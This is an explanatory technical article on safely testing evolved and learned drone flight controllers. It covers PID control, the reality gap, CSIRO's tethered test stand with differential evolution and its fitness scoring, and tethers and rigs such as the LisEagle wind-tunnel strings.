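# Safe testing of learned flight controllers on real drones: tethers, monitoring and recovery

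## Why new flight controllers are tried on real drones, and how they fail

A multirotor is a drone that flies on several fixed propellers and steers by changing their speeds. A quadrotor has four propellers and a hexacopter has six. The flight controller is a program that reads measurements of the drone's motion and sends new commands to the motors many times a second. Engineers traditionally write and adjust this program by hand. For more than twenty years, researchers have also had computers search for good controllers, by trial and error or by a procedure modelled on evolution. The search also turns up many bad controllers, which can destroy a drone in under a second. Safe testing covers the methods for flying these candidate controllers on real drones despite that risk.

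### How a multirotor flies

Each propeller pushes air down, which produces an upward force called thrust. A level quadrotor hovers when its four thrusts add up to its weight and climbs when they add up to more. Differences between the thrusts tilt it. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) gives the usual equations for a cross-shaped frame with arms of length $L$ and propellers that produce thrusts $f_1$ to $f_4$. The torque that rolls the drone sideways is $L(f_4 - f_2)$, and the torque that pitches it forward or back is $L(f_3 - f_1)$. Air resistance on each spinning propeller also twists the frame the opposite way, so two propellers turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, and in hover the twists cancel. Speeding up the pair that spins one way and slowing the other pair changes the drone's heading, or yaw, without changing its total thrust.

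A quadrotor can push itself sideways only by tilting. To go left, it tilts left so that part of its thrust points left, and later tilts back to stop. Because it can move in six ways (three directions and three rotations) but has only four motors, *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks* (2024) and control engineers generally call it an underactuated system.

A tilted multirotor does not level itself, because its thrust tilts with the frame. If a small mismatch between two motors gives the drone a steady angular acceleration of 10 radians per second squared, which is modest for a small machine, then after half a second it has tilted by ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25 radians, about 72 degrees. Less than a third of its thrust then acts upward, and the drone accelerates sideways as it falls. The controller has to make small corrections continually to prevent this.

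### What a flight controller computes

Most flight controllers make those corrections with PID control, a rule that reacts to the error $e$, the difference between the value the drone should have (a height, say) and the value it has:

$$u = K_P\,e + K_I \int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The output $u$ is the correction, and the integral runs over the flight so far. The three constants are the gains, and tuning a PID controller means choosing them. If a drone hovers 5 cm too low, the first term adds thrust in proportion to that error. On its own it would overshoot, because the drone would still be rising when it reached the right height. The third term depends on how fast the error is changing, so it reduces thrust as the gap closes. The second term adds up past error, so if a load keeps dragging the drone slightly low, thrust builds until the error is gone. If the gains are too low, the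 drone responds sluggishly and drifts, and if they are too high, it overcorrects and each swing can be larger than the last.

Because a multirotor moves by tilting, designers usually nest two control loops. The outer loop compares the drone's position with the target position and sets a target tilt. The inner loop compares the actual tilt with the target tilt and adjusts the motor speeds. *A Generalized Thrust Estimation and Control Approach for Multirotors Micro Aerial Vehicles* (2024) describes this as the most common arrangement and gives the widely used PX4 autopilot as an example. Howard (2017), in *On Self-Adaptive Mutation Restarts for Evolutionary Robotics with Real Rotorcraft*, used the same structure at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, on a platform that evolves controllers on a tethered drone. Each flight controller consists of six PID controllers, for roll, pitch, yaw,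 height and the two horizontal positions. Each PID controller has three gains, so 18 numbers define the flight controller.

### Evolved and learned controllers

An evolutionary method starts with a population of candidates, for instance 20 random sets of those 18 gains. The drone tries to fly with each candidate, which receives a fitness score. The method then recombines and randomly alters the old candidates to make new ones, tests those in flight, and keeps the better performers. Each round is called a generation.

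Broadly, a learned controller is any controller that a program has improved from data or experience. The two common cases are controllers with evolved gains and controllers in which a neural network replaces some of the PID loops. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The network outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates fifty times a second, and a conventional controller turns these into motor commands. Reinforcement learning, the most familiar way to train such a network, adjusts it to raise a reward, such as one for staying close to a planned path.

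Several safe-testing methods also rely on a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from a few measurements and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Given the scores of a few gain settings, it can predict the score of an untried one, with a narrow margin of error if similar settings have been tested in flight and a wide one if not. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) use one in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* to estimate the part of a quadrotor's motion that their equations leave out.

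Automatic search is useful in practice because drones differ. *A Staged Approach to Evolving Real-world UAV Controllers* (Howard and Elfes, 2019) notes that the CSIRO platform found working gains for a drone with a heavy off-centre load, which commercial self-tuning autopilots could not do.

### The reality gap

Searching for a controller in simulation avoids damaging the drone and lets many trials run at once. But every simulation leaves something out, so a controller made in simulation can perform worse on the real aircraft. This loss of performance is called the reality gap.

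*Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* (Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues, 2014) describes a controller evolved in simulation for the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram drone with flapping wings and two tiny cameras. The drone had to find an 80 cm window in the wall of a room and fly through it. The controller was a small tree of if-then rules for steering, evolved over 150 generations of 100 candidate trees, with six simulated flights per tree. That is about 90,000 flights, far too many for a real drone that can stay up for nine minutes. After pruning, the best tree had eight nodes. It turned the drone gently right by default, hard right near a wall, and moderately left when the window was in view. It succeeded in 88% of 250 simulated trials, compared with 82% for a set of rules written by a person.

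On the real drone neither set of rules worked at first. The simulated drone could not turn in a radius tighter than 1.25 m; the real one turned in 0.5 m and answered its controls more than twice as fast. Drafts near the window pushed it off course, and in the real room the window detector never reached the level of certainty that the evolved rules required. The researchers adjusted the evolved rules by hand over about three flights of three minutes each, until the drone moved much as it had in simulation. They gave the hand-written rules eight such flights. Then each set made 26 test flights. The evolved rules got through the window in 54% of them and the hand-written ones in 46%. (Howard later cited the 46% as the evolved rules' result before adjustment, which is a mistake.)

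That is 14 successful flights against 12, and there were too few flights to rank the two. The drop from 88% to 54% is much too large to be due to chance, although the real room was also smaller than the simulated one. A person controlled the drone's height throughout, so the rules only had to steer.

Simulations and training methods have improved a great deal since then. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), controllers trained in simulation completed a sequence of target changes on a real drone and settled on each target without lasting error. Their time-weighted tracking error, which penalises errors more the longer they last, was still 35 to 60% higher than in simulation. A navigation controller in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) went straight from simulation to a real quadrotor and touched no obstacles in about ten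 flights. Such results depend on careful preparation. According to *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), basic controllers trained in idealised simulations often fail catastrophically on hardware.

The usual practice in 2026, as Ren and colleagues describe it, is to train a controller in simulation while randomly varying properties such as mass and drag, and then to fly it without further learning. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks before full deployment. The controller first runs in a second, different simulator, and then flies a real drone in an empty space while a computer feeds it images of simulated obstacles. These checks lower the risk of the first real flights, but a team still finds out in real flight whether the controller works. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop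 of 47 specialists, lists better methods for moving controllers from simulation to reality as work for the next two to four years.

A controller that no longer learns also cannot adapt to a draining battery or a worn propeller. This is one reason some researchers now train on the aircraft itself. Ren and colleagues' quadrotor started with a cautious controller and raised its top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. Howard and Elfes go furthest, arguing that only evolving a controller in reality guarantees its performance there. An earlier helicopter experiment showed that whether this holds depends on how closely the test resembles free flight.

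### How a bad controller does damage

Flipping is the quickest failure. A sign error or a far too high gain in the roll or pitch loop makes the controller speed up the wrong propellers, and once the drone tilts past 90 degrees, its thrust drives it into the ground. Weak or badly balanced gains more often make the drone sink, or drift and correct too late, so that it hits the floor or a wall. Even light contact can break a propeller. On research drones, the expensive parts may instead be the onboard sensors and computers, according to Sun and colleagues.

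A bad yaw gain sets the drone spinning, which is mostly harmless in open air but winds up any cable or tether. Motors can overheat without a crash. Gains that are too high make the commands jump between extremes, and a drone that pushes at full power against the floor or a tether draws a heavy current without moving. Howard's platform ends a flight when the current passes 15 amperes.

Even a good controller can wreck a drone if it acts on a false position, because it flies the drone to the wrong place. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a quadrotor learned to right itself after a fall, simulation and reality differed most in how far the drone drifted. The likely cause was the optical-flow sensor, a camera that estimates speed from the apparent movement of the ground. Howard and Elfes had a similar problem when something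 blocked a camera's view of the drone's tracking light.

### Earlier ways round the danger

One early approach was to use an aircraft that collisions would hardly damage. In *Evolving Vision-Based Flying Robots*, Zufferey, Floreano and colleagues (2002) evolved small neural networks on a helium blimp about a metre long, with six bumpers, in a room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres with striped walls. Each of the 60 networks in a generation flew twice for 40 seconds, and its fitness was the average forward speed. A separate controller kept the height. Good behaviour appeared in all five runs in under 20 generations, or two to three days of work. The best networks bumped into walls to straighten their course, then switched the motors off and bounced back. The method does not carry over to a multirotor because it depends on slow flight.

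In *Robustness analysis of evolutionary controller tuning using real systems*, Gongora, Passow and Hopgood (2009) evolved only the heading and height control of a real 210-gram indoor model helicopter. For heading, they fixed it to a turntable that could swing 90 degrees each way. Every test took 20 seconds, with another 20 for the motors to cool. For height, they built a light aluminium stand that let the helicopter rise 1.4 metres but not tilt or turn, with springs to cancel the stand's weight. A typical run tested 600 candidates. The same gains scored differently from one test to the next, so the researchers flew the best few repeatedly and chose the most consistent.

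When Gongora and colleagues took the helicopter off its stands, the heading controller still worked, apart from a constant offset, but the height controller became very unstable. The springs had cancelled the stand's weight but not its mass, so the helicopter had responded sluggishly during evolution. Evolution had compensated with a large integral gain, which was far too high for free flight. Removing the integral term fixed most of the problem. The team concluded that the restraint had reintroduced the reality gap, with effects much like those of a simulator. This is the most direct evidence that a safety measure can harm the controller it is meant to protect, and it weakens the claim that evolving on the real machine guarantees a working controller.

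Ghiglino, Forshaw and Lappas (2014), in *Online Evolutionary Swarm Algorithm for Self-Tuning Unmanned Flight Control Laws*, moved on to multirotors, using a search method modelled on foraging bees. Howard describes the aircraft as hexacopters, though the title of the group's earlier paper, *Online PID Self-Tuning Using an Evolutionary Swarm Algorithm* (2013), refers to quadrotor results. Howard reports that tuning during flight did nearly as well as tuning beforehand. But the set-up needed an expensive infrared motion-capture system, and people often had to step in, such as to change batteries. That limits how many controllers a team can try.

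Other groups relied on human pilots or safety nets. Fisac and colleagues describe autonomous helicopters that a trained pilot could take over by remote control at any moment, and an aerobatic quadrotor that flew inside a net. Both methods worked for those demonstrations, but Fisac and colleagues write that handing control to a pilot is "notoriously prone to result in accidents". A person needs about a quarter of a second to react, half the time the drone in the earlier example took to tilt by 72 degrees. A net keeps the drone away from bystanders and walls but doesn't stop it from hitting the floor.

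Later researchers gave these jobs to hardware and software. A tether stops the drone before it flips or hits a wall. A monitor ends the test when the drone's measured state passes a set limit, and a trusted backup controller takes over faster than a pilot could. Researchers can calculate the drone's motion to find the last moment when that takeover would still work. They can also use a Gaussian process to predict which candidate controllers are riskiest and avoid flying them, and they can widen the limits as the controller improves.

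## How a drone can fly and score hundreds of controllers without a person

CSIRO researchers combined several of these measures in one test stand, so that a drone could try out controllers around the clock. Howard and Merz (2015), in *A platform for the direct hardware evolution of quadcopter controllers*, tuned all of a quadrotor's gains at once, starting from random values and without a mathematical model of the aircraft. They had good hover controllers within 12 hours, and the stand could run unattended for more than 24 hours. Howard used a hexacopter in 2017, and Howard and Elfes ran longer flights and repeated them more often in 2019.

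The stand tests candidates in generations of 20. For each one, a computer loads the candidate's 18 gains into the flight controller, the drone tries to fly a set course for up to a minute, and the computer adds up a score. The drone then returns to its starting pose before the next candidate is tested.

### The test stand

The drone flies over a solid floor covered with foam matting, under a metal frame covered in mesh. Two nylon wires tie it to the middle of the floor and keep it from flipping. A camera and a strip light sit on top of the frame, 2 metres up. In 2017, the usual flying area was about 60 cm across.

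A fan blows air at the drone at about 5 metres per second and swings through 120 degrees with a period of 10 seconds. Howard and Elfes call this strong wind. It would be a gentle breeze outdoors, but the drone has to hold its position to within a few centimetres while the wind keeps changing direction.

A 24-volt cable supplies power, so nobody has to change batteries. This also makes the tests fairer, because a draining battery gives less thrust for the same command, which would put candidates that flew late in the charge at a disadvantage. But the power cable hangs from the drone in every flight, so evolution fits the gains to a drone with a cable attached. A serial cable connects the drone to the host computer, which runs the experiment as an extended state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of modes and changes mode when a stated condition holds.

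### Measuring the drone's state

The stand needs good measurements because the controller uses them to fly the drone and the computer uses them to score the controller. In the 2019 version, an inertial measurement unit (a package of motion sensors) on the drone measures roll, pitch and yaw 250 times a second. An optical range finder helps to measure height 20 times a second. The overhead camera tracks a light on the drone to measure the drone's horizontal position 60 times a second. Howard puts the error at under 5 mm for position and under 2 degrees for heading, without the infrared motion-capture system that Ghiglino and colleagues needed.

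No sensor measures speed directly, so the computer estimates it by fitting a straight line through the drone's last five positions. If it used only two neighbouring camera frames, a 5 mm position error over a sixtieth of a second would add an error of 0.3 metres per second. If the position errors are independent, fitting five positions cuts their effect to less than a quarter of what it would be with two, although the estimate lags by about two frames.

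Howard and Elfes also bypassed the inertial unit's built-in filters and wrote their own, because they wanted full control over how raw readings became the estimates used for flying and scoring.

### Filling the first population

An experiment starts with random gains, each between zero and a ceiling. The ceiling is the largest command a loop may give divided by the largest error it may react to. For example, the height loop may give a command of up to 300 units, on a scale where the motors run from 1090 to 1950, and it treats any error above 10 cm as 10 cm, so the ceiling for its gains is 300 / 10 = 30.

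Most combinations of random gains fly badly or not at all. To enter the population, a candidate has to keep the drone in the air for 0.2 seconds while trying to hover at 10 cm. A single hop is enough, since a ball tossed 5 cm up stays in the air just as long. The test still removes candidates that never leave the floor, which would all score nearly the same, leaving little basis for selection. The computer draws new gains until 20 candidates have passed. Howard and Elfes do not report how many fail first, so it is unclear how long this stage takes.

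### Making new controllers by differential evolution

The search method is differential evolution, which Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997. It makes new candidates out of the differences between old ones. For each member of the population, the parent $p$, it picks three members at random, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and combines them into a donor:

$$v = r_3 + F\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

$F$ is a number between 0 and 2 that sets the size of the step. Crossover then mixes the donor with the parent to make a child. For each of the 18 gains, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the crossover rate $CR$, the child takes the donor's gain, and otherwise it keeps the parent's. The computer also picks one gain at random that always comes from the donor, so that no child is an exact copy of its parent.

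Here is the calculation for the three height gains alone, with $F = 0.5$ and $CR = 0.5$. The numbers are invented.

| | $K_P$ | $K_I$ | $K_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| $r_2$ | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| $F(r_1 - r_2)$ | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| $r_3$ | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Donor $v$ | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Parent $p$ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Child | 10 | 2 | 3 |

In this example, $K_P$ is the gain that must come from the donor. The random number for $K_I$ is 0.7, so the child keeps the parent's value of 2. For $K_D$ it is 0.3, so the child takes the donor's value of 3.

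The child then flies the drone. If it scores higher than its parent, it replaces the parent. Otherwise, the computer discards it. The computer compares each child only with its own parent, so the best controller found so far stays in the population until its child scores higher.

The step sizes largely adjust themselves. Early on, the 20 candidates lie far apart, so the difference between any two is large and the children land far from their parents. As the population settles on one kind of controller, the differences shrink and the search makes finer changes. Howard and Elfes also let $F$ and $CR$ vary during the run.

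The procedure doesn't predict whether a child will fly, so each one has to be tested in flight. The child in the table reacts to a height error two and a half times as strongly as its parent, with half the damping, so it may well overshoot and hit the floor even if all four controllers that contributed to it flew safely. The stand therefore has to survive bad candidates throughout the run, not only at the start.

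### The course

In Howard's 2017 version, a flight lasts 40 seconds and the target changes every 8 seconds. The drone first hovers 10 cm up with a heading of 40 degrees. It moves 8 cm north and 8 cm west while turning to 0 degrees, then climbs to 14 cm while moving 16 cm south and 16 cm east. It then returns to the centre with a heading of 80 degrees, and finally turns back to 40 degrees.

These small movements test all six PID loops. Because the drone has to tilt to move sideways, a poor roll or pitch loop shows up as a position error even though the targets don't specify roll or pitch. The 2019 flights last 60 seconds, with a new target every 10 seconds. The target moves to each new position at a fixed rate (10 cm per second horizontally) to avoid sudden jumps.

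### Turning a flight into a score

The computer scores the drone 250 times a second and adds up the points. Howard and Elfes use one formula for nearly all the terms. For an error $e$, such as the distance from the target height, it gives

$$f(e) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{4} + \dfrac{3}{4}\cdot\dfrac{l_c - e}{l_c} & \text{if } e \le l_c \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{4}\cdot\dfrac{l - e}{l - l_c} & \text{if } l_c < e < l \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } e \ge l \end{cases}$$

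The two constants, the core range $l_c$ and the full range $l$, are 3 cm and 20 cm for height. A drone at the right height scores 1, and one that is 1 cm off scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75. An error of 3 cm scores 0.25, and an error of 10 cm scores 0.25 × 10/17, or about 0.15.

Each extra centimetre from the target lowers the score by a quarter of a point inside the core, but by only about 0.015 outside it. The steep slope inside the core separates good controllers from very good ones. Outside it, a poor controller still gets some credit for moving slightly closer to the target, so evolution can select for small improvements.

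| What the term measures | Error that scores 0.25 | Error that scores 0 | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3 cm | 20 cm | 1 |
| Horizontal position | 7 cm | 20 cm | 1 |
| Heading | 10° | 30° | 1 |
| Roll and pitch angle (scored separately) | 3° | 15° | 2 |
| Horizontal speed | 0.2 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 |
| Vertical speed | 0.1 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 |
| Roll and pitch rate (scored separately) | 30°/s | 250°/s | 2 |
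| Motor commands within their limits | – | – | 1 |

The last term, as Howard defines it, is 0 when a motor command reaches its limit and 1 otherwise. The most a drone can earn is 10 points each time, or 10 × 250 × 60 = 150,000 for a full flight. (Anyone who looks up Howard's 2017 formulas should know that they contain a misprint. Taken literally, they give a drone exactly on target 0.25 for height and a drone at the edge of the core 1.)

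Only three of the ten points depend on being in the right place. The other seven reward steady flight, so a drone that sat in the middle of the floor with its motors idling would earn eight or nine. Howard ends any flight in which the drone has not moved after 5 seconds, and describes this as a way to save time. The rule also prevents a drone from scoring well by sitting still, because 5 seconds on the floor earn at most about 11,000 points.

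The speed terms also penalise movement that the course requires. A drone that correctly follows its target at 10 cm per second scores 0.625 for horizontal speed, so no controller can reach the maximum score, even without wind. In Howard's most successful set of runs, the best controllers averaged about 127,000 against a maximum of 160,000 (the 2017 version scored 400 times a second for 40 seconds).

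### Why a failed flight keeps its points

When the stand cuts a flight short because the drone is in danger, the candidate keeps the points it has earned. Suppose two candidates each earn 6 points every time the computer scores them, which is 250 times a second. If one fails after 2 seconds and the other after 4, they finish with 3,000 and 6,000 points. If every failure scored zero, the two would tie, as would most of the first generation. Evolution could then make progress only if a controller happened to fly the whole course.

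Points are only added, never subtracted, so the score favours controllers that stay in the air. A flawless flight that ends after 30 seconds earns 75,000 points, the same as a full-length flight that scores half the maximum. Evolution therefore selects controllers that avoid dangerous states, without a separate penalty for those states.

### Flying the good ones again

As with Gongora and colleagues' helicopter, two flights with the same gains rarely get the same score. The sensors are imperfect, and the fan keeps swinging between flights, so each candidate meets the wind at a different point in the fan's cycle. Howard and Elfes let the fan keep swinging on purpose, so that evolution can't fit the gains to one pattern of gusts.

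To make up for this, any candidate that finishes the course flies it twice more and gets the average of the three scores. In 2017 the total was two flights. If the variation between flights is random, an average of three scores varies about 58% (1/√3) as much as a single score. The repeats also expose controllers that got through once by luck. A candidate that scores 90,000 and then fails early twice, with 10,000 and 20,000, ends up with 40,000. Howard and Elfes count a controller as a success only if it finishes all three flights, and the run ends when all 20 members of the population succeed.

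A controller that fails is not flown again, so an unlucky gust can eliminate a good candidate. Its parent stays in the population, however, and the search loses little more than one flight. In return, the stand spends hardly any time on bad controllers. One that fails after 2 seconds uses only 2 seconds of flight, while a successful one takes three minutes. A generation of 20 successes takes an hour in the air, so the repeats take the most time towards the end of a run, when the candidates are closest in quality and hardest to rank.

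A controller keeps its average score for as long as it stays in the population. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple search methods do much worse if they test the parent again each time a child challenges it. One unlucky retest makes a good parent look bad, and a worse child then easily replaces it. A score that is too high does less damage, because the search can usually find a nearby solution that deserves it. The proofs concern much simpler problems than tuning an 18-gain controller in the wind, so they support CSIRO's choice only by analogy.

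The number of repeats could also vary between controllers. The method in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (2024) estimates during the search how many evaluations each candidate needs, weighing the expected improvement against the evaluations required. CSIRO's rule, which gives one flight to controllers that fail and three to the rest, is a crude version of this.

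### Resetting the drone and rerunning faulty trials

Controllers can be compared fairly only if they start from the same place, because a drone that starts near the edge of its space, with a wire almost taut, has a harder test than one that starts in the middle. Howard and Elfes return the drone to the centre of the floor between evaluations, with its heading within 60 degrees of zero. Howard's 2017 version did this only for successful controllers. Until a controller succeeded, he cared more about finding one that could fly at all than about ranking them accurately, and skipping the reset presumably saved time. Neither paper explains how the drone gets back to its starting pose. Howard and Elfes refer readers to Howard's longer 2017 paper, *A platform that directly evolves multirotor controllers*, for the full description of the stand.

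Equipment faults sometimes spoil a trial. According to Howard and Elfes, the usual causes are a blocked tracking light and errors in the data link. The score then does not measure the quality of the gains, so without a check the computer could discard a good candidate or, worse, keep a bad one. Error-detection software identifies these trials and runs them again.

Howard and Elfes do not say which signs the software checks for. A simple one would be an implausibly large jump in position. The stand ends any flight in which the drone moves faster than 50 cm per second horizontally, so a drone within that limit moves less than 1 cm between two camera frames. If its measured position jumps by 5 cm, the measurement is almost certainly wrong.

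### Running for a week

Howard and Elfes write that the stand can run back-to-back experiments for more than a week without human intervention. They give no log of stoppages or repairs, so it is hard to know how often it ran that long, but the volume of their published work makes the claim believable. Howard's 2017 study consisted of 40 complete evolutionary runs on a real hexacopter. Based on the number of generations he reports, those runs covered more than 30,000 candidates, far too many to test by hand.

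Howard and Elfes also used the stand to check their result. They varied two of the best controller's three height gains at a time, over ten settings each, and left its other loops unchanged. They flew each combination 20 times, which made 3 × 100 × 20 = 6,000 flights, or up to 100 hours in the air. The best scores on this grid came within 3% of the evolved controller's. When the integral gain was too low, the drone did not take off in time, and when the derivative gain was too low, it overshot until the stand ended the flight. The test shows that the evolved height loop was close to the best available for that controller. It does not show that evolution had found the best possible gains, as Howard and Elfes conclude, because they varied only the height gains.

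Howard and Elfes report that the stand accepts any hovering drone with a frame under 800 mm, and they tested it on two quadrotors and a hexacopter. The search needs no model of the drone and can run again if the drone carries a new load, but it takes a large number of flights. Ren and colleagues show that a method can save many flights if it starts from a working controller and a model of the aircraft. They added a 60-gram load to their quadrotor, clipped the tips of its propellers, and then did both at once. Each change at first made the drone stray far from its path, but the learning software corrected for it within one iteration.

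## Tethers and test rigs

A tether is a wire or string that ties an aircraft to a fixed point. It hangs slack while the drone stays inside the allowed space and goes taut at the edge. A bad controller can still make a tethered drone lurch, but only over a short distance, which limits how much speed the drone can gather.

A drone whose motors can lift twice its weight accelerates upward at about 9.8 metres per second squared at full power. Starting from rest, it reaches a speed of $\sqrt{2ad}$ after a distance $d$, which is 2.1 metres per second after 22 cm and 6.3 after 2 metres. The energy of the impact is proportional to the distance, so it is about nine times as great after 2 metres as after 22 cm. The tether also has to keep the drone from turning over, which a drone can do in very little space.

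### Two nylon wires

Two 22 cm wires tie the drone to the floor of the CSIRO stand. Howard and Elfes give this as the greatest length that still prevents a flip. The wires stop the drone from tilting more than 60 degrees or turning more than 160 degrees either way. The course only requires headings between −5 and 85 degrees, so a working controller has plenty of room to turn.

Howard and Elfes do not explain the geometry, but the floor probably helps prevent flips. To flip, a drone has to pass through a tilt of 90 degrees, with one side pointing straight down. Suppose a drone measures 25 cm from its centre to the outer edge of its propellers (an invented size). At a tilt of $\theta$, its lowest point is $25\sin\theta$ cm below its centre. If a wire keeps the centre within 22 cm of the floor, the low side touches the matting at about 62 degrees, and the drone cannot turn any further. With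 a 30 cm wire, it could turn over in the air.

A single wire attached to the middle of the frame would do this, but the drone could spin until the wire wound up. If two wires attach at different points, turning the drone makes them cross, which shortens their reach and resists further turning.

All this leaves little room to fly. Five of the ten best controllers evolved on the short wires struggled when Howard and Elfes flew them on a 62 cm tether.

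### Strings for a drone that cannot hover

A multirotor in trouble can switch to a trusted controller and hover, or drop 20 cm onto foam. A winged drone can do neither, because its wings lift it only while air flows over them. At 8 metres per second, it crosses a ten-metre room in 1.25 seconds.

Jeger, Wüest and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive morphing of wing and tail for stable, resilient, and energy-efficient flight*, worked with such a drone at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland. Their LisEagle weighs 752 grams, spans 1.52 metres, and has feathered wings and a feathered tail that change shape in flight. Its controller commands seven movable surfaces and a propeller. A crash could delay the team by weeks or months. A major repair might also change how the drone flies, so later measurements would no longer match earlier ones.

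The team flew the LisEagle in front of an open-jet wind tunnel, which blows a steady stream of air into the room. A drone that flies into the stream at the speed of the air stays in one place, so a tether can hold even an aircraft that must keep moving through the air to fly. Strings above and below the LisEagle stay slack while it remains within a space of about 40 × 20 × 20 cm.

Each string is part elastic and part inextensible. The elastic part softens the stop. A drone of mass $m$ and speed $v$ that comes to rest over a distance $d$ experiences an average force of $mv^2/2d$. For the LisEagle at 1 metre per second, that is 38 newtons over 1 cm, about five times its weight, but only 3.8 newtons over 10 cm. The inextensible part keeps the drone from travelling too far, since a string made entirely of elastic would stretch much further under the same load.

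The strings are attached so that the drone can rotate freely even when they are taut. It needs this freedom because the team used the set-up to tune its rotation-rate controller. A taut string that pulled with 4 newtons at a point 10 cm from the centre of mass would exert a torque of 0.4 newton-metres, which the controller would have to counteract during tuning. If the strings blocked rotation altogether, the controller's integral term would keep building up against an error it could not remove, and the drone would jerk when the strings went slack. CSIRO's wires do block rotation, but only at angles where the flight has already failed.

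### Searching for better settings in flight

The LisEagle flew on its strings for about 200 minutes without major damage, and only a few servos (the small motors that move the surfaces) and feathers wore out. The strings also let the team run tests that would be reckless in free flight, such as pushing the drone with a rod, disturbing the air over its right wing, and freezing some of its surfaces in mid-flight. With the twist of both wings frozen, it flew stably at 8 metres per second but not at 10 or 12.

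They then let a computer search for the wing and tail positions that used the least energy. Three numbers between −1 and 1 set the resting positions of the tail spread, the wing sweep and the wing twist. The search method was Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. The rule for choosing is called expected improvement:

$$EI(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; e_{\text{best}} - e(x) - \xi\right)\right]$$

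Here $e(x)$ is the uncertain prediction of the energy used at setting $x$, and $e_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest energy so far. The margin $\xi$, which the team set to 0.05, makes the search less likely to pursue tiny gains near a setting already tested.

Suppose the prediction for setting A is 0.10 units better than the best so far, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The prediction for setting B is no better than the best so far, but its standard deviation is 0.30. The expected improvement is about 0.054 for A and 0.096 for B, so the computer tries B. The rule favours settings with uncertain predictions, and the drone will not fly with some of them.

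Each run covered 20 settings. The first was the starting position, the next three came from a mathematical model of the drone, and the method chose the other 16. For each setting, the computer moved the surfaces gradually, waited 5 seconds for the flight to settle, and averaged the power use over 10 seconds. A run therefore took at least five minutes, long enough for a drone in free flight at 8 metres per second to cover 2.4 km.

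The gradual change was probably necessary, because the body turned at more than 1 radian per second when the team hung the drone from a cable in still air and moved its surfaces abruptly. During the search, the computer counted any setting as unstable if the drone turned faster than 0.5 radians per second or strayed more than 13 cm from its target.

After an unstable setting, the computer moved the surfaces back to their starting positions, loaded a saved set of gains and continued the search. It also recorded the setting as slightly worse than the starting position, so that the search would not return to it. A much worse score might have steered the search away from good settings nearby as well. The strings were still needed because, if the drone hovered in the middle of its free space, they went taut after 10 cm in two of the three directions, before the drone reached the 13 cm limit.

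The best settings used 11.5% less energy than the starting position at 8 metres per second and 4.4% less at 12. At every speed they also beat the settings that came from the model. Jeger and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, but their test compares readings taken five times a second over ten seconds of flight, which are not independent. The best of 20 noisy measurements also tends to look better than it is, which is a bigger concern for the 4.4% saving than for the 11.5%. The air was also much steadier than it is outdoors.

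### How a tether can spoil a test

A tether can make a bad controller look good. Suppose a 2 kg drone on the CSIRO wires has gains that give it 10% more thrust than it needs to hover. It rises until the wires are taut and then pulls on them with about 2 newtons. If it drifts 5 cm sideways, the wires slope and pull it back towards the centre with about 2 × 5/22 = 0.45 newtons. The wires also level the drone, because when one side rises, the wire on that side tightens.

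This drone would stay upright and nearly still with hardly any control. It would hover at the wrong height, but seven of the ten points in CSIRO's score are for steady flight. Evolution would select such controllers, and they would fail as soon as someone removed the wires.

Howard and Elfes end any flight in which the drone climbs above 18 cm, which they treat as pulling on the tether, so the drone earns no further points by leaning on the wires.

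However, their published numbers are not quite consistent. In the 2019 course, drones on the short wires hover at 20 cm, so the rule as printed would end every flight that reached its target. The limit may have been carried over from Howard's 2017 version, which used it with target heights of 10 and 14 cm.

A tether can also make a good controller look bad if the controller's target is too close to the edge of the allowed space. *Learning Agile Tensile Perching for Aerial Robots from Demonstrations* shows the problem in a different setting.

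In that 2025 paper, a quadrotor wraps a one-metre tether around a perch and then hangs from it. The researchers switch off the position loop once the tether has wrapped, because the loop would otherwise push against the taut tether and cause oscillations. The same problem arises on a test stand if the controller's target lies beyond the reach of the wires. Howard's course narrowly avoids this, because its farthest target is about 18 cm from the anchor, which leaves 4 cm of slack if his wires were also 22 cm long.

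A tether adds weight even when slack, and the drone lifts more of it as it climbs. A power cable adds to the load. Jeger and colleagues powered the LisEagle from a fixed supply but left the battery on board so that the drone kept its normal weight.

### Rigs that free only some axes

A rig can reduce the danger further by holding the aircraft and letting it move only in chosen ways. A gimbal, for example, uses nested rings to let a drone rotate about all three axes while its centre stays in place. This is useful for tuning the roll, pitch and yaw loops, but the rings add inertia, and the test cannot show whether the drone holds its height or position.

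The height stand of Gongora and colleagues had a similar flaw, because its springs left the rotors to move the arm's mass $m_s$. A thrust $T$ gave the helicopter an acceleration of

$$a = \frac{T - mg}{m + m_s}$$

If the arm added a fifth to the mass, the helicopter would respond a sixth more weakly to every command than in free flight. The team also completed fewer runs on the stand, because they could not cool the motors with a fan between tests without the height sensor detecting the fan.

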